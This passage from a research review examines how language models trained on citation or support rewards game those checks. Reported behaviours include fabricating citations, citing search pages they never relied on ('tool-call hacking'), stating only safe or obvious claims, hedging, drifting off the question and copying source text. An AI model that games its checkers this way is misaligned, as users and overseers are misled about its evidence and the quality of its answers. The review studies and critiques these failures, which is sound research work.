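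Twelve checkpoints (saved versions) of open models answered the questions, four each from Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each set of four includes a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, a version after preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and a final release. For Tülu 3, the final release was also trained with reinforcement learning.

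Every checkpoint answered each question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one explained that admitting uncertainty is better than guessing, and one asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. This produced 43,200 answers. Naboulsi looked up the citations in databases, and an LLM judge with web search checked those the databases couldn't confirm.

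Asking for citations raised the estimated share of the post-trained models' answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34.2% under the neutral prompt to 73.7%. In the base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, but this doesn't make them more honest, because they mostly stopped citing anything. Asking for a longer answer raised the post-trained models' share only to about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase.

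These figures are corrected for mistaken database confirmations. The registered plan was to accept every citation that the databases confirmed, but a hand check of 20 confirmations found that only 12 were right. Without the correction, the post-trained models reach 57.2% when asked for citations, and the pattern is the same.

The number of citations per answer, averaged over all four prompts, also rose during post-training:

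| Model family | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

The last stage added almost nothing. Most of the rise in fabrication had also appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, with no real difference between preference tuning and the final release. This counts against the idea that rewards cause fabrication, because supervised fine-tuning only imitates examples. A reward could still have contributed indirectly if someone chose those examples because they looked well sourced.

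One of the main predictions failed. Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise most steeply on questions with obscure sources, where a model probably can't recall the real reference and inventing one helps most. The estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases on those questions, but it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more raised this to 83%, and the estimated rise was then slightly steeper on questions with well-known sources.

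The larger sample also weakened the finding about base models. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B fabricated in 47.8% of its answers, and in 71.7% when asked for citations, an increase much like that of a post-trained model. Naboulsi has no explanation for this.

To see what a careless grader might reward, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and publication venues looked. The model chose the final OLMo 2 release over the base model in 85.8% of pairs, but in only 51.6% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the preference was almost entirely for quantity. A reward like this would increase with each citation, as a sum of points does, but wouldn't even require the source to exist.

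It is unknown whether any real reward worked this way, because Naboulsi compared existing checkpoints and never changed a reward. Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions, so they give two citations when asked for two, whether or not they can produce real ones. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. The study's exact rates are also uncertain. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled alone, about 78% of the citations the system flagged as fabricated were fabricated, and the system caught about 78% of all the fabricated ones.

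### Citing pages without relying on them

A program can rule out invented references by checking that each page an agent cites is among its search results. But the agent can still cite a real page that played no part in its reasoning. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a broader form of this problem, which they call "tool-call hacking": an agent earns high rewards by calling its tools in the right format and answering correctly, while its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return.

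Ma and colleagues' main example is DeepResearcher, an existing agent whose training rewards format and correct answers but not citations. It shows only what can happen without a citation reward. They retrained it with an additional tool. Afterwards, 94.6% of its tool calls were web searches and only 3.2% used the browser, so it rarely opened the pages it found. That is a poor way to do research, but it doesn't prove that the agent ignored its evidence, because search results include short extracts from the pages.

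In a more telling test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher continued reasoning as if the search had found the information. The agent trained with Proof-of-Use marked the response as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues write that this difference holds across questions, but they show only one example and don't report how often it occurs.

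Under Proof-of-Use, the agent must begin each step after a tool call by declaring whether the response was helpful and, if so, listing the identifiers of the passages that helped. The reward is the average of three parts:

- **Valid citations:** A step gets +1 if the declaration is well formed and consistent and the identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise. An agent could pass by declaring every response helpful and citing any passage in it.
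- **Sensitivity to evidence:** The training program tests one step per rollout. If the agent answered "yes", the program replaces the cited passages with off-topic text and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, and no fall earns nothing. If the agent answered "no", the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in that probability.
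- **The final answer:** Early in training, this part depends more on how well the cited evidence supports the answer, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. As accuracy improves, the weight shifts towards correctness.

On seven sets of questions, an LLM judge marked 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points more of the Proof-of-Use agent's answers correct than of the retrained DeepResearcher's. The agent also scored 0.6 to 7.6 points higher on all seven for word overlap with the reference answers, a measure that needs no judge. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Proof-of-Use agent first learned from examples written by GPT-5. But those examples can't explain the whole gain. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the agent scored 45.5% after learning from the examples and 67.2% after reinforcement learning.

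The Proof-of-Use agent was also less easily distracted by a useless tool. On a set of biomedical questions, adding such a tool lowered its score from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. These results measure answers and tool choice. To measure reliance on evidence, Ma and colleagues would need to run the corrupted-response test on many questions and report how often each agent fails it.

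The sensitivity test also affects how many passages the agent should cite to maximize its reward, because the program replaces only the cited ones. Suppose that two passages contain the same fact. If the agent cites one, the other stays in place, the verdict probably remains "yes", and the reward is close to zero. If it cites both, the fact disappears and the reward is high. This encourages the agent to cite passages that honestly corroborate each other, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues would penalize. But an agent that cites every passage in the response can also get the full reward, since the replacement leaves nothing useful behind and the formula subtracts nothing for passages that didn't help. Ma and colleagues don't report how many passages their agent cites per step, so we can't tell from their results whether it learned to do this.

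## Saying less, saying the obvious and drifting off the question

Besides adding citations, a model can raise its score by changing which statements it makes. The simplest way is to make fewer statements.

### Why an average rewards caution

The support rate and citation recall are both averages, so a model can raise them by removing whatever fails the check. In the answer about autumn leaves, deleting the unsupported sentence about red pigments raises recall from 2/3 to 1. If the model keeps that sentence and adds a trivial one, such as "Chlorophyll makes leaves green", citing passage A, recall rises to 3/4. Adding ten trivial sentences raises it to 12/13, or 92%. Recall can't reach 1 this way because the unsupported sentence still counts.

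Padding an answer with a safe claim can raise its support rate more than deleting an unsupported claim. If only one claim out of ten has support, deleting an unsupported claim raises the rate from 10% to 11%, while adding a safe one raises it to 18%. The two changes have about the same effect when half of the claims have support. A model therefore gains more per claim from padding when most of its claims are unsupported, and more from deletion when most are supported.

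A model can't be sure in advance which claims the checker will accept. Suppose it could make four claims, with chances of support of 99%, 95%, 90% and 70%. The expected support rate is the average chance of the claims it includes, which is 88.5% for all four and 99% for the safest one alone. The model therefore scores highest by stating only the safest claim, although most readers would want more than that.

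Some stricter rewards require every claim in the answer to have support. If each claim independently passes 95% of the time, an answer with twenty claims receives the reward 36% of the time and an answer with five claims receives it 77% of the time, although the expected share of supported claims is 95% for both. An all-or-nothing reward therefore favours short answers even when every claim is equally reliable.

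Shortening is one of four ways to raise recall in the leaves example without any mistake by the checker:

| Behaviour | Change to the answer | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening | Delete sentence 3 | 1 |
| Vagueness | Replace sentence 3 with "Other pigments also affect a leaf's colour", citing B | 1 |
| Repetition | Add "Trees no longer make chlorophyll in autumn", citing A | 3/4 |
| Irrelevance | Add "Farmers make syrup from the sap of sugar maples", citing C | 3/4 |

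Vagueness works because a passage that supports a claim also supports any weaker claim that follows from it. A passage that says a drug lowers blood pressure also supports the claim that the drug may lower it, but the reverse isn't true. So if the checker is accurate, hedging a claim never lowers the support rate and sometimes raises it.

### When the evidence is thin

Deleting sentence 3 isn't necessarily gaming. If the search returned only passages A, B and C, the model has no source for its statement about anthocyanins. A careful writer would leave the statement out, or tell the reader that the sources don't explain the reds. But if another passage in the search results did explain them, the reader would lose an explanation that the model could have cited, though citation recall is 1 in both cases.

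ALCE's formula even penalizes a model for admitting the gap. The sentence "These sources don't explain the red colours" has no citation, so it counts as unsupported and recall stays at 2/3. Under Shao and colleagues' reward, the same sentence gets the full score if the judge decides it needs no citation.

Whether a hedge is appropriate also depends on the source. If a study found weak signs that a drug helps, "may help" is accurate and "helps" is an error. If it found a clear effect, "may help" leaves out information.

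Refusing to answer can be reasonable too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small open models to support their claims and to decline unanswerable questions. Before training, one of them, Qwen3-4B, wrote biographies from memory in which only 28.7% of the claims were correct. After training, it declined about 30% of the biography questions, which was probably the better response to many of them given how often it had been wrong.

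Researchers can test whether a model refuses to answer for good reason by asking the same questions again and requiring a guess. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their training cut the model's wrong answers to short factual questions from 60.6% to 27.6%, partly because it said "I don't know" more often. When they told it to guess, it was about as accurate as before training. It had kept its knowledge and was mostly withholding answers that would have been wrong.

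A score that leaves out refusals can still give a false impression of progress. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-examined five published training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* One of them, KnowRL, rewards a refusal more than a wrong answer. Its score on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, rose from 2.00 to 5.71, but the trained model declined most of the questions and the metric counts only those it attempted. The model had become more selective, so the higher score doesn't show that it knew more.

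### Shorter answers after training

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) explains short answers by pointing out that stating one correct fact earns the same perfect support rate as stating fifty, and is much easier to do without a mistake. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer questions from memory. In the first stage, the model wrote ten answers to each training question, and the team fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest support rate. Averaged over six test sets, the support rate rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. This stage also taught the model to reason at length before answering, so selecting answers by support rate may not be the only cause.

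The two models that Wang, Yang and colleagues trained became even briefer. For long answers, the models received a reward of 1 if a judge found support for every claim and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content. The results below come from FACTS Grounding, which tests how a model answers from a document that the user supplies. That task is closer to writing a cited answer than writing from memory is.

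| | MiMo-7B before | MiMo-7B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with every claim supported | 35.0% | 82.3% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Support rate | 85.2% | 95.4% | 83.6% | 92.6% |
| Claims per answer | 14.2 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |

By these figures, MiMo-7B went from about 12.1 supported and 2.1 unsupported claims per answer to 5.9 and 0.3. It lost more than three supported claims for each unsupported one it dropped, and Qwen3-4B lost a little under three. Some of the lost claims may have been padding, but Wang, Yang and colleagues themselves describe overly brief and uninformative answers as reward hacking.

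The deduction of up to 0.2 for thin content didn't prevent this. The team also tried a bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's, but it hardly raised the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly did raise it, but gave the lowest accuracy of the three approaches on all three tests of long answers.

A claim count doesn't show whether the missing claims mattered. In a follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured coverage with a checklist of key points for each question, which two language models wrote and a third merged. They again trained Qwen3-4B with an all-or-nothing support reward, this time without a deduction for thin content. On FACTS Grounding, the share of fully supported answers rose from about 44% to 81%. The number of claims fell by about half, from 9.5 to 4.6, and the coverage score fell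 from 0.60 to 0.43. Coverage fell less steeply than the number of claims, which suggests that the model dropped some inessential material along with points readers needed.

The main result, a fall in coverage from 0.459 to 0.334 across four test sets, is less reliable. Most of the fall comes from biographies written from memory, where Qwen3-4B's coverage fell sharply after training on any of the rewards, including one that was based only on coverage. The support reward is therefore unlikely to have caused that part of the fall.

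Training on support alone had a more drastic effect in early runs with another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues had to add a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

But an all-or-nothing reward doesn't always shorten answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues also used one, and their models made nearly as many correct claims as before training but far fewer false ones. For Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3%. On AlpacaEval, a general test of how well a model follows instructions, the model's score fell by only 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when they used the support rate as the reward.

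Several differences could explain why these answers kept their detail. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a KL penalty, which Wang, Yang and colleagues removed in their 2025 experiment. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why the loss on such tests was small. And their reward requires only that the retrieved documents don't contradict the answer. A true detail that the documents never mention isn't penalized under this rule, but a citation reward would count it as unsupported. Citation training is therefore closer to the case in which the answers shrank.

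### Repeating what is obviously true

A model can keep its answers long by filling them with statements that are almost certain to pass. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in scores that split a text into small claims and check each one against a reference such as Wikipedia. The paper calls the share of supported claims "factual precision", which is unrelated to citation precision. In its simplest example, a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human." ten times has a factual precision of 100%, because every claim is true.

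Their remedy, CORE, is a filter that runs after the splitting and before the checking. It decides which claims count, in three steps:

1. An entailment model tests whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from. A set minimum share of the claims that CORE keeps must pass, which guards against errors in the splitting.
2. The entailment model compares the claims with each other. If one entails another, CORE can keep only one of the two.
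3. Each claim gets a weight for how informative it is. CORE has a list of statements that are true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". A second model estimates how probable the claim is given each of these statements, and the weight is the negative logarithm of the highest probability. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets about 4.6.

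CORE then subtracts a small amount from every weight, so that claims with almost no information fall below zero and drop out. From the rest, it selects the set of claims with the largest total weight that satisfies these conditions. The ten claims about Biden all entail each other, so at most one could be selected, but its weight is too low, and none of the ten earns credit.

Jiang and colleagues also give the example of a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins that splits into four claims: he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, he was the Command Module Pilot, and he was a pilot. Each claim entails the next, so an ordinary score counts essentially one fact four times. CORE keeps only the first, which is the most informative. If the year were wrong, the ordinary score would be 3/4 and CORE's would be 0. This prevents a model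 from getting easy credit for the vaguer claims when the full claim is wrong, but it is a harsh penalty for one wrong detail.

To test the filter, the team wrote obvious and repetitive biographies of five people by hand and used them as examples to generate many more. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much weaker GPT-2 to write in each style. The table shows factual precision for biographies, in per cent.

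| Text | Without CORE | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, obvious | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, obvious | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without CORE, GPT-2 beats Mistral's ordinary biographies by 28 points just by stating the obvious. Repetition works less well for GPT-2, probably because it has to produce a correct fact about the person before it can repeat it. With CORE, the ordinary biographies score highest. The filter also lowers the scores of ordinary answers, by about 4 points for the biographies and 12 for a set of medical questions.

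In a second test, the team inserted false statements into ordinary biographies and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. Fewer than ten such sentences raised the factual precision of the corrupted biographies above that of the originals. With CORE, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the originals.

These experiments show that the score is easy to fool, but not that training on it produces such text, because Jiang and colleagues taught the models to write this way from examples. CORE also doesn't prevent models from shortening their answers, since a single correct and informative claim still scores 100%. Preventing this requires a term that rewards coverage, such as F1 at K. CORE detects irrelevant facts only with an optional relevance check, because a fact about the wrong subject can be both unique and informative.

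### Accurate answers to a different question

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a model drift off the question in their early training runs. When asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer had a high support rate and plenty of detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article.

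Their reward therefore has three parts. VeriScore, an automatic method, extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares each with web search results. If it finds T claims, of which F are supported, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0).

The first part is the support rate, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance and general quality, and is scored by having the original Llama model write its own answer to the question and judge which of the two answers is better. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

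The table gives the results with and without each part, averaged over the six test sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred the answer over the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

| Reward | Support rate (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Support only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
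| Support and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Support and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

With support as the only reward, the answers didn't lose detail. They had more supported claims than the original model's answers, though GPT-4o still rated them lower. The extra 1 in the denominator discourages very short answers, because a single supported claim earns only 1/2. Amatya and colleagues point out that, at a fixed support rate, the support reward keeps growing with the number of claims. But the effect is tiny for long answers: at a support rate of 75%, going from 40 to 50 claims raises the reward only from 0.732 to 0.735. A likelier explanation for the retained detail is that about half of the original model's claims had support.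 At that rate, adding a safe claim raises the reward about as much as cutting an unsupported one, and the trained model did both.

Adding the reward for detail made the problem worse, even though the scores for support and detail both improved. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had raised both scores by adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. They don't report how many of these statements there were, and a win rate also reflects style and other aspects of quality.

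The relevance reward brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered the support rate by 1.6 points. It was not enough when the weight on detail was ten times higher, at λ = 0.1. Doubling the supported claims from 30 to 60 then adds about 0.07 to the reward, not far below the 0.1 for beating the reference answer. A model can therefore make up for losing some comparisons by listing enough facts.

Matching the answers by length didn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, the team trained the model on pairs of answers that differed in support but were within about 10% of each other in length. The support rate reached 67.8% and the number of supported claims rose slightly, to 25.7, but the win rate fell to 37.8%.

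Evidence that these gains hold up elsewhere is limited. The evaluation used a different version of VeriScore and a different judge from those in training, which makes it less likely that the model had only adapted to one checker. However, no people rated the answers. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with a tenth of the steps, the support rate rose by only 1 to 3 points and the number of supported claims fell. They don't treat this as a refutation, because their training was so much shorter.

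They did find that 36% of the biographies from their version of the model contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant to the question. The model had been trained so little that many of these claims may reflect the original model's habits. When Amatya and colleagues excluded irrelevant claims from the score, the support rate fell by 4 to 15 points for every training method that produced long answers. Irrelevant claims can therefore account for part of a high support rate, whichever method is used.

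None of these studies score citations. The models answer from memory, and the checker looks for evidence that they never saw. The same arithmetic applies to citation recall, which, like VeriScore, doesn't measure whether a statement answers the question. Drifting may even be easier for a model that cites, because every retrieved passage, like the one about syrup, contains statements that the passage is sure to support. The sizes of the effects in these studies don't apply to models that cite, because a model that answers from memory has to know a fact before it can add it.

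*From Refuse to Richness* ran the closest test of the three-part reward on supplied documents. It kept the rewards for detail and relevance but made the support part all-or-nothing. After training, Qwen3-4B made 8.9 claims per answer on FACTS Grounding, nearly as many as the 9.5 it made before. But the DeepSeek model fell from about 18 claims to 7.5, and its coverage was lower than after training on support alone.

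### Vagueness and hedging

The studies by Wang, Yang and colleagues and by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues count claims but don't measure how specific they are. The idea that training on a support score makes answers vaguer is therefore only an inference from the formula.

Harmful vagueness would be hard to measure, as two answers printed by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues show. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model stated that its emergency department has over 170,000 visits a year, a figure it had invented. The trained model wrote only that the department is one of the busiest in the city, which is vaguer but better than an invented figure. It also wrote that the hospital had "undergone significant transformations", which would be true of almost any old hospital. If missing numbers and dates were counted as losses, the first change would look like a loss, and the remark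 about transformations would raise a support score as readily as a useful fact.

Some developers already guard against hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a penalty that is meant to stop a model from gaming the judge through systematic hedging. Each description is allowed a certain number of uncertain phrases based on its length. Every phrase beyond that multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by almost 40%. For cited answers, an allowance based only on length would also penalize a model that reports honestly on uncertain studies, so developers would need to check each hedge against the wording of its source.

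## Copying the source

A model can raise its support score by copying sentences from the source. Vague claims also pass the checker because they assert little, but copying doesn't make the answer shorter or less specific.

### Why copied sentences pass

A passage entails each of its own sentences, so an accurate checker accepts a copy. A paraphrase may fail because the model accidentally changes the meaning or because the checker rejects a faithful paraphrase. Suppose a model paraphrases correctly 96% of the time, and the checker accepts 99% of copied sentences, 90% of correct paraphrases and 5% of wrong ones. A paraphrase then passes 86.6% of the time (0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.05), about 12 points below the rate for a copy. With a perfect checker the gap would still be 4 points, so a better checker weakens the incentive to copy but doesn't remove it.

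Copying can counteract another kind of gaming. In the earlier calculation, blind-spot claims replaced supported claims because they passed 99% of the time and supported claims passed only 90% of the time. If the model copied all its supported claims from the source and these also passed 99% of the time, blind-spot claims would have no advantage.

Whether copying harms readers depends on what they need. For a statute or a drug dose, the exact words may be best. Someone who asks why leaves change colour probably wants an explanation that combines several sources and omits irrelevant details, which a string of copied sentences doesn't do. A copied sentence can also be unclear out of context, for example if it starts with "It" and the model didn't copy the sentence before it.

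### Source overlap and density

Research on automatic summaries uses two measures of copying. Source overlap is the share of words in a text that also appear in its source. Most papers call this "coverage", but it doesn't measure how much of the needed information an answer contains. Density also reflects how long the copied stretches are. Each word scores the length of the copied stretch it belongs to, or 0 if the source doesn't contain it, and density is the average score.

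Here are three ten-word sentences, compared with passage A on autumn leaves:

| Sentence | Source overlap | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Trees stop making chlorophyll, the pigment that makes leaves green. | 100% | 10 |
| Leaves lose their green colour because trees stop making chlorophyll. | 60% | 1.8 |
| The green pigment makes trees stop making chlorophyll in autumn. | 100% | 2.6 |

In the second sentence, "leaves" and "green" are one-word matches and "trees stop making chlorophyll" is a four-word match, so the density is (1 + 1 + 4 × 4) / 10 = 1.8. The third sentence is false, although passage A contains every word of it. A text can have high overlap just by using the source's vocabulary, but its density is high only if it repeats whole phrases.

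### A summarizer trained on an entailment reward

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) measured copying before and after training on a support reward. Their model writes one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles from the XSum dataset, which uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and the rest as the source. That sentence often contains facts that are missing from the rest, so a model trained on these examples also learns to add unsupported details.

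The team started with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on XSum, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. An entailment model from the *TRUE* project estimated the probability that the article entailed each finished summary, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. Raising the probability from 1% to 50% adds 3.9 to the reward, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds less than 0.1. Once a summary has clear support, copying more of the article therefore adds almost nothing to the reward.

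With the KL penalty, the full reward is

(1 − α) × log(probability of entailment) − α × (KL penalty),

where α is 0.1 in one version and 0.2 in the other. The two versions also differ in how randomly they choose words, so a comparison between them doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. As another comparison, Roit and colleagues used no reinforcement learning and instead fine-tuned T5-XXL only on the 60% of examples that the checker accepted.

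| | Starting model | Filtered examples | Reward, α = 0.2 | Reward, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the checker (%) | 63.9 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Supported, according to people (%) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Contains the important information, according to people (%) | 61.6 | 61.3 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Source overlap (%) | 68.9 | 69.2 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
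| Length (tokens) | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The checker accepted far more summaries than people did, partly because raters had to answer "no" for any slight deviation from the article. But with the weaker penalty, the checker's acceptance rate rose by 31 points and the human rate by 29, so most of that improvement was real.

The close match may be partly due to chance. With the stronger penalty, the checker's figure rose by 19 points and the human figure by only 12, and with filtered examples the gains were 11 and 4 points. The checker scored the whole test set, but the human ratings covered only 100 summaries, each rated by three people. The margin of error on each human percentage is at least 5 points, which is small enough to confirm a large gain under the weaker penalty but too large to show how closely the checker's gain matched it. The score from a second automatic checker, which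 compares answers to questions drawn from the summary and the article, also improved, from 41.1 to 54.8.

The higher source overlap comes mostly from shorter summaries rather than more copying. Multiplying average length by average overlap gives about 15 words from the article and 6.7 other words per summary before training, and 13.3 and 4.4 afterwards. The model used slightly fewer of the article's words but cut proportionally more of its other words, many of which were probably invented details. Density rose, so the copied stretches became a little longer, but it stayed below 1.

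Roit and colleagues also examined what changed when the checker's verdict on a summary flipped during training. They looked at 60 such cases, nearly all flips from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model left out a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13, it replaced a specific detail with a broader one, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". This small sample is direct evidence that a support reward can make a model vaguer. The raters still found that the trained model's summaries included the important information more often, so most of the lost details were probably minor or wrong.

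Smaller models did worse. With the stronger penalty, a 220-million-parameter version ended up writing summaries about half as long as the references, which Roit and colleagues describe as hacking the reward. They suggest that a larger starting model is better at assigning low probability to uninformative summaries, which would make the KL penalty more effective.

### Telling better support from more copying

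The earlier paper *FEQA* (2020), which proposes checking summaries by asking questions about them, had already reported that models make more factual errors as they move further from the source's wording. A training method could therefore appear to reduce errors just by making the model copy more.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) designed a test for this in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They sorted the training examples by how much each reference summary overlapped with its source, split them into four equal groups, and fine-tuned BART, an older language model, on each group. The four resulting models serve as controls because they copy to different degrees and none uses a special method to improve support. To pass the test, a new method has to produce better-supported summaries than a control that copies equally often.

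The team tested the models on Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. Three people judged each of 200 headlines per model. The last column of the table gives an estimated score for a control with the same overlap, found by drawing a straight line between the two nearest controls.

| Model | Source overlap (%) | Supported, according to people (%) | Control with the same overlap (%) |
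|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 (copies least) | 50.3 | 71.8 | – |
| Control 2 | 60.6 | 79.5 | – |
| Control 3 | 73.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Control 4 (copies most) | 86.9 | 89.2 | – |
| Trained on all examples | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Word-level filter | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

Loss truncation, which ignores the training examples that the model predicts worst, raised the share of supported headlines by almost 4 points over ordinary training, but a control with the same amount of source overlap did at least as well without it. Such a control also did at least as well as the word-level filter, which trains the model only on the words that a separate checker accepts. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from these kinds of methods comes from copying.

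The test shows that the two methods were no better than a simple alternative, but not that they worked by copying. As the controls' overlap with the source increases from the level of ordinary training to that of loss truncation, their scores rise by only about 0.6 points, so the extra copying alone accounts for little of the gain. The model trained on all examples also copied more than control 3 but made more errors. The controls must therefore have another advantage, perhaps that their training examples contained fewer unsupported statements.

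The selector did better than its control. It picks the headline that copies least among those from the four controls that a checker accepts. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgments to make this choice, the source supported 98% of the headlines, and the overlap was only 63.6%. A model can therefore stay faithful to its source without copying much, if something reliable identifies the good paraphrases.

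Roit and colleagues didn't build such controls, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much copying could explain. Their source overlap rose by 6 points. Among the Gigaword controls, a 6-point difference in overlap corresponds to a difference of at most 5 points in support. On WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, it corresponds to about 16 points on average, which is still only about half of the 29-point gain that human raters found.

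### When copied answers are less useful

Copying can also make an answer less helpful. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, asked people to rate answers from four commercial search engines in early 2023. The engine with the best citation precision received the lowest ratings for usefulness, and the one with the worst precision received the highest:

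| Search engine | Citation precision (%) | Usefulness (out of 5) | Similarity to the cited evidence (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| Perplexity | 72.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that Bing Chat had high precision because it stayed close to its sources' wording, and that this made its answers less useful when the sources didn't fit the question. Their example is an essay question on whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. The web pages Bing Chat found were about biological evolution, and it copied statements from them anyway, so its citations were accurate but its answer was about the wrong subject.

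The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The −0.96 correlation between precision and usefulness comes from only four systems, whose usefulness ratings all lie within 0.3 points of each other. Perplexity had the lowest similarity and still came second for precision. YouChat supported only 11% of its statements with citations, so its high usefulness rating mostly reflects uncited text. Liu and colleagues also compared finished products, so their results don't show whether training on a citation reward causes copying.

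### Copying in recently trained models

Some developers of research agents treat copying as a form of gaming. Shao and colleagues say their training can detect and discourage word-for-word copying of search results to maximize citation precision. Huang and colleagues remark that their model's answers became more extractive after training. Neither group reports a measured rate of copying during training.

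*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers a related task, in which models answer questions about long documents but don't write citations. It measures copying in the reasoning that precedes the answer, counting a three-token sequence as copied if it also appears in the prompt.

For each training question, the team knew which parts of the document contained the evidence. In one experiment, they gave 1 point for a correct answer, plus 0.1 times the share of the reasoning that overlapped with this evidence. In another, they also subtracted 0.3 times the overlap with the rest of the document. The table compares both with a reward for correct answers alone. The average score covers four tests, and the other two rows come from one of them, a retrieval test called Ruler.

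| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, documents of up to 32,000 tokens | Correctness only | With evidence reward | With evidence reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80.2 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| Share of reasoning copied | 35.7% | 36.6% | 27.0% |
| Length of reasoning (tokens) | 2,808 | 5,727 | 2,066 |

Rewarding overlap with the right evidence made the answers worse. For the smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, it cut the average score on longer documents from 70.2 to 61.9. The share of copied text hardly changed, but the reasoning became twice as long, so the number of copied sequences rose from about 1,000 to 2,100 per question.

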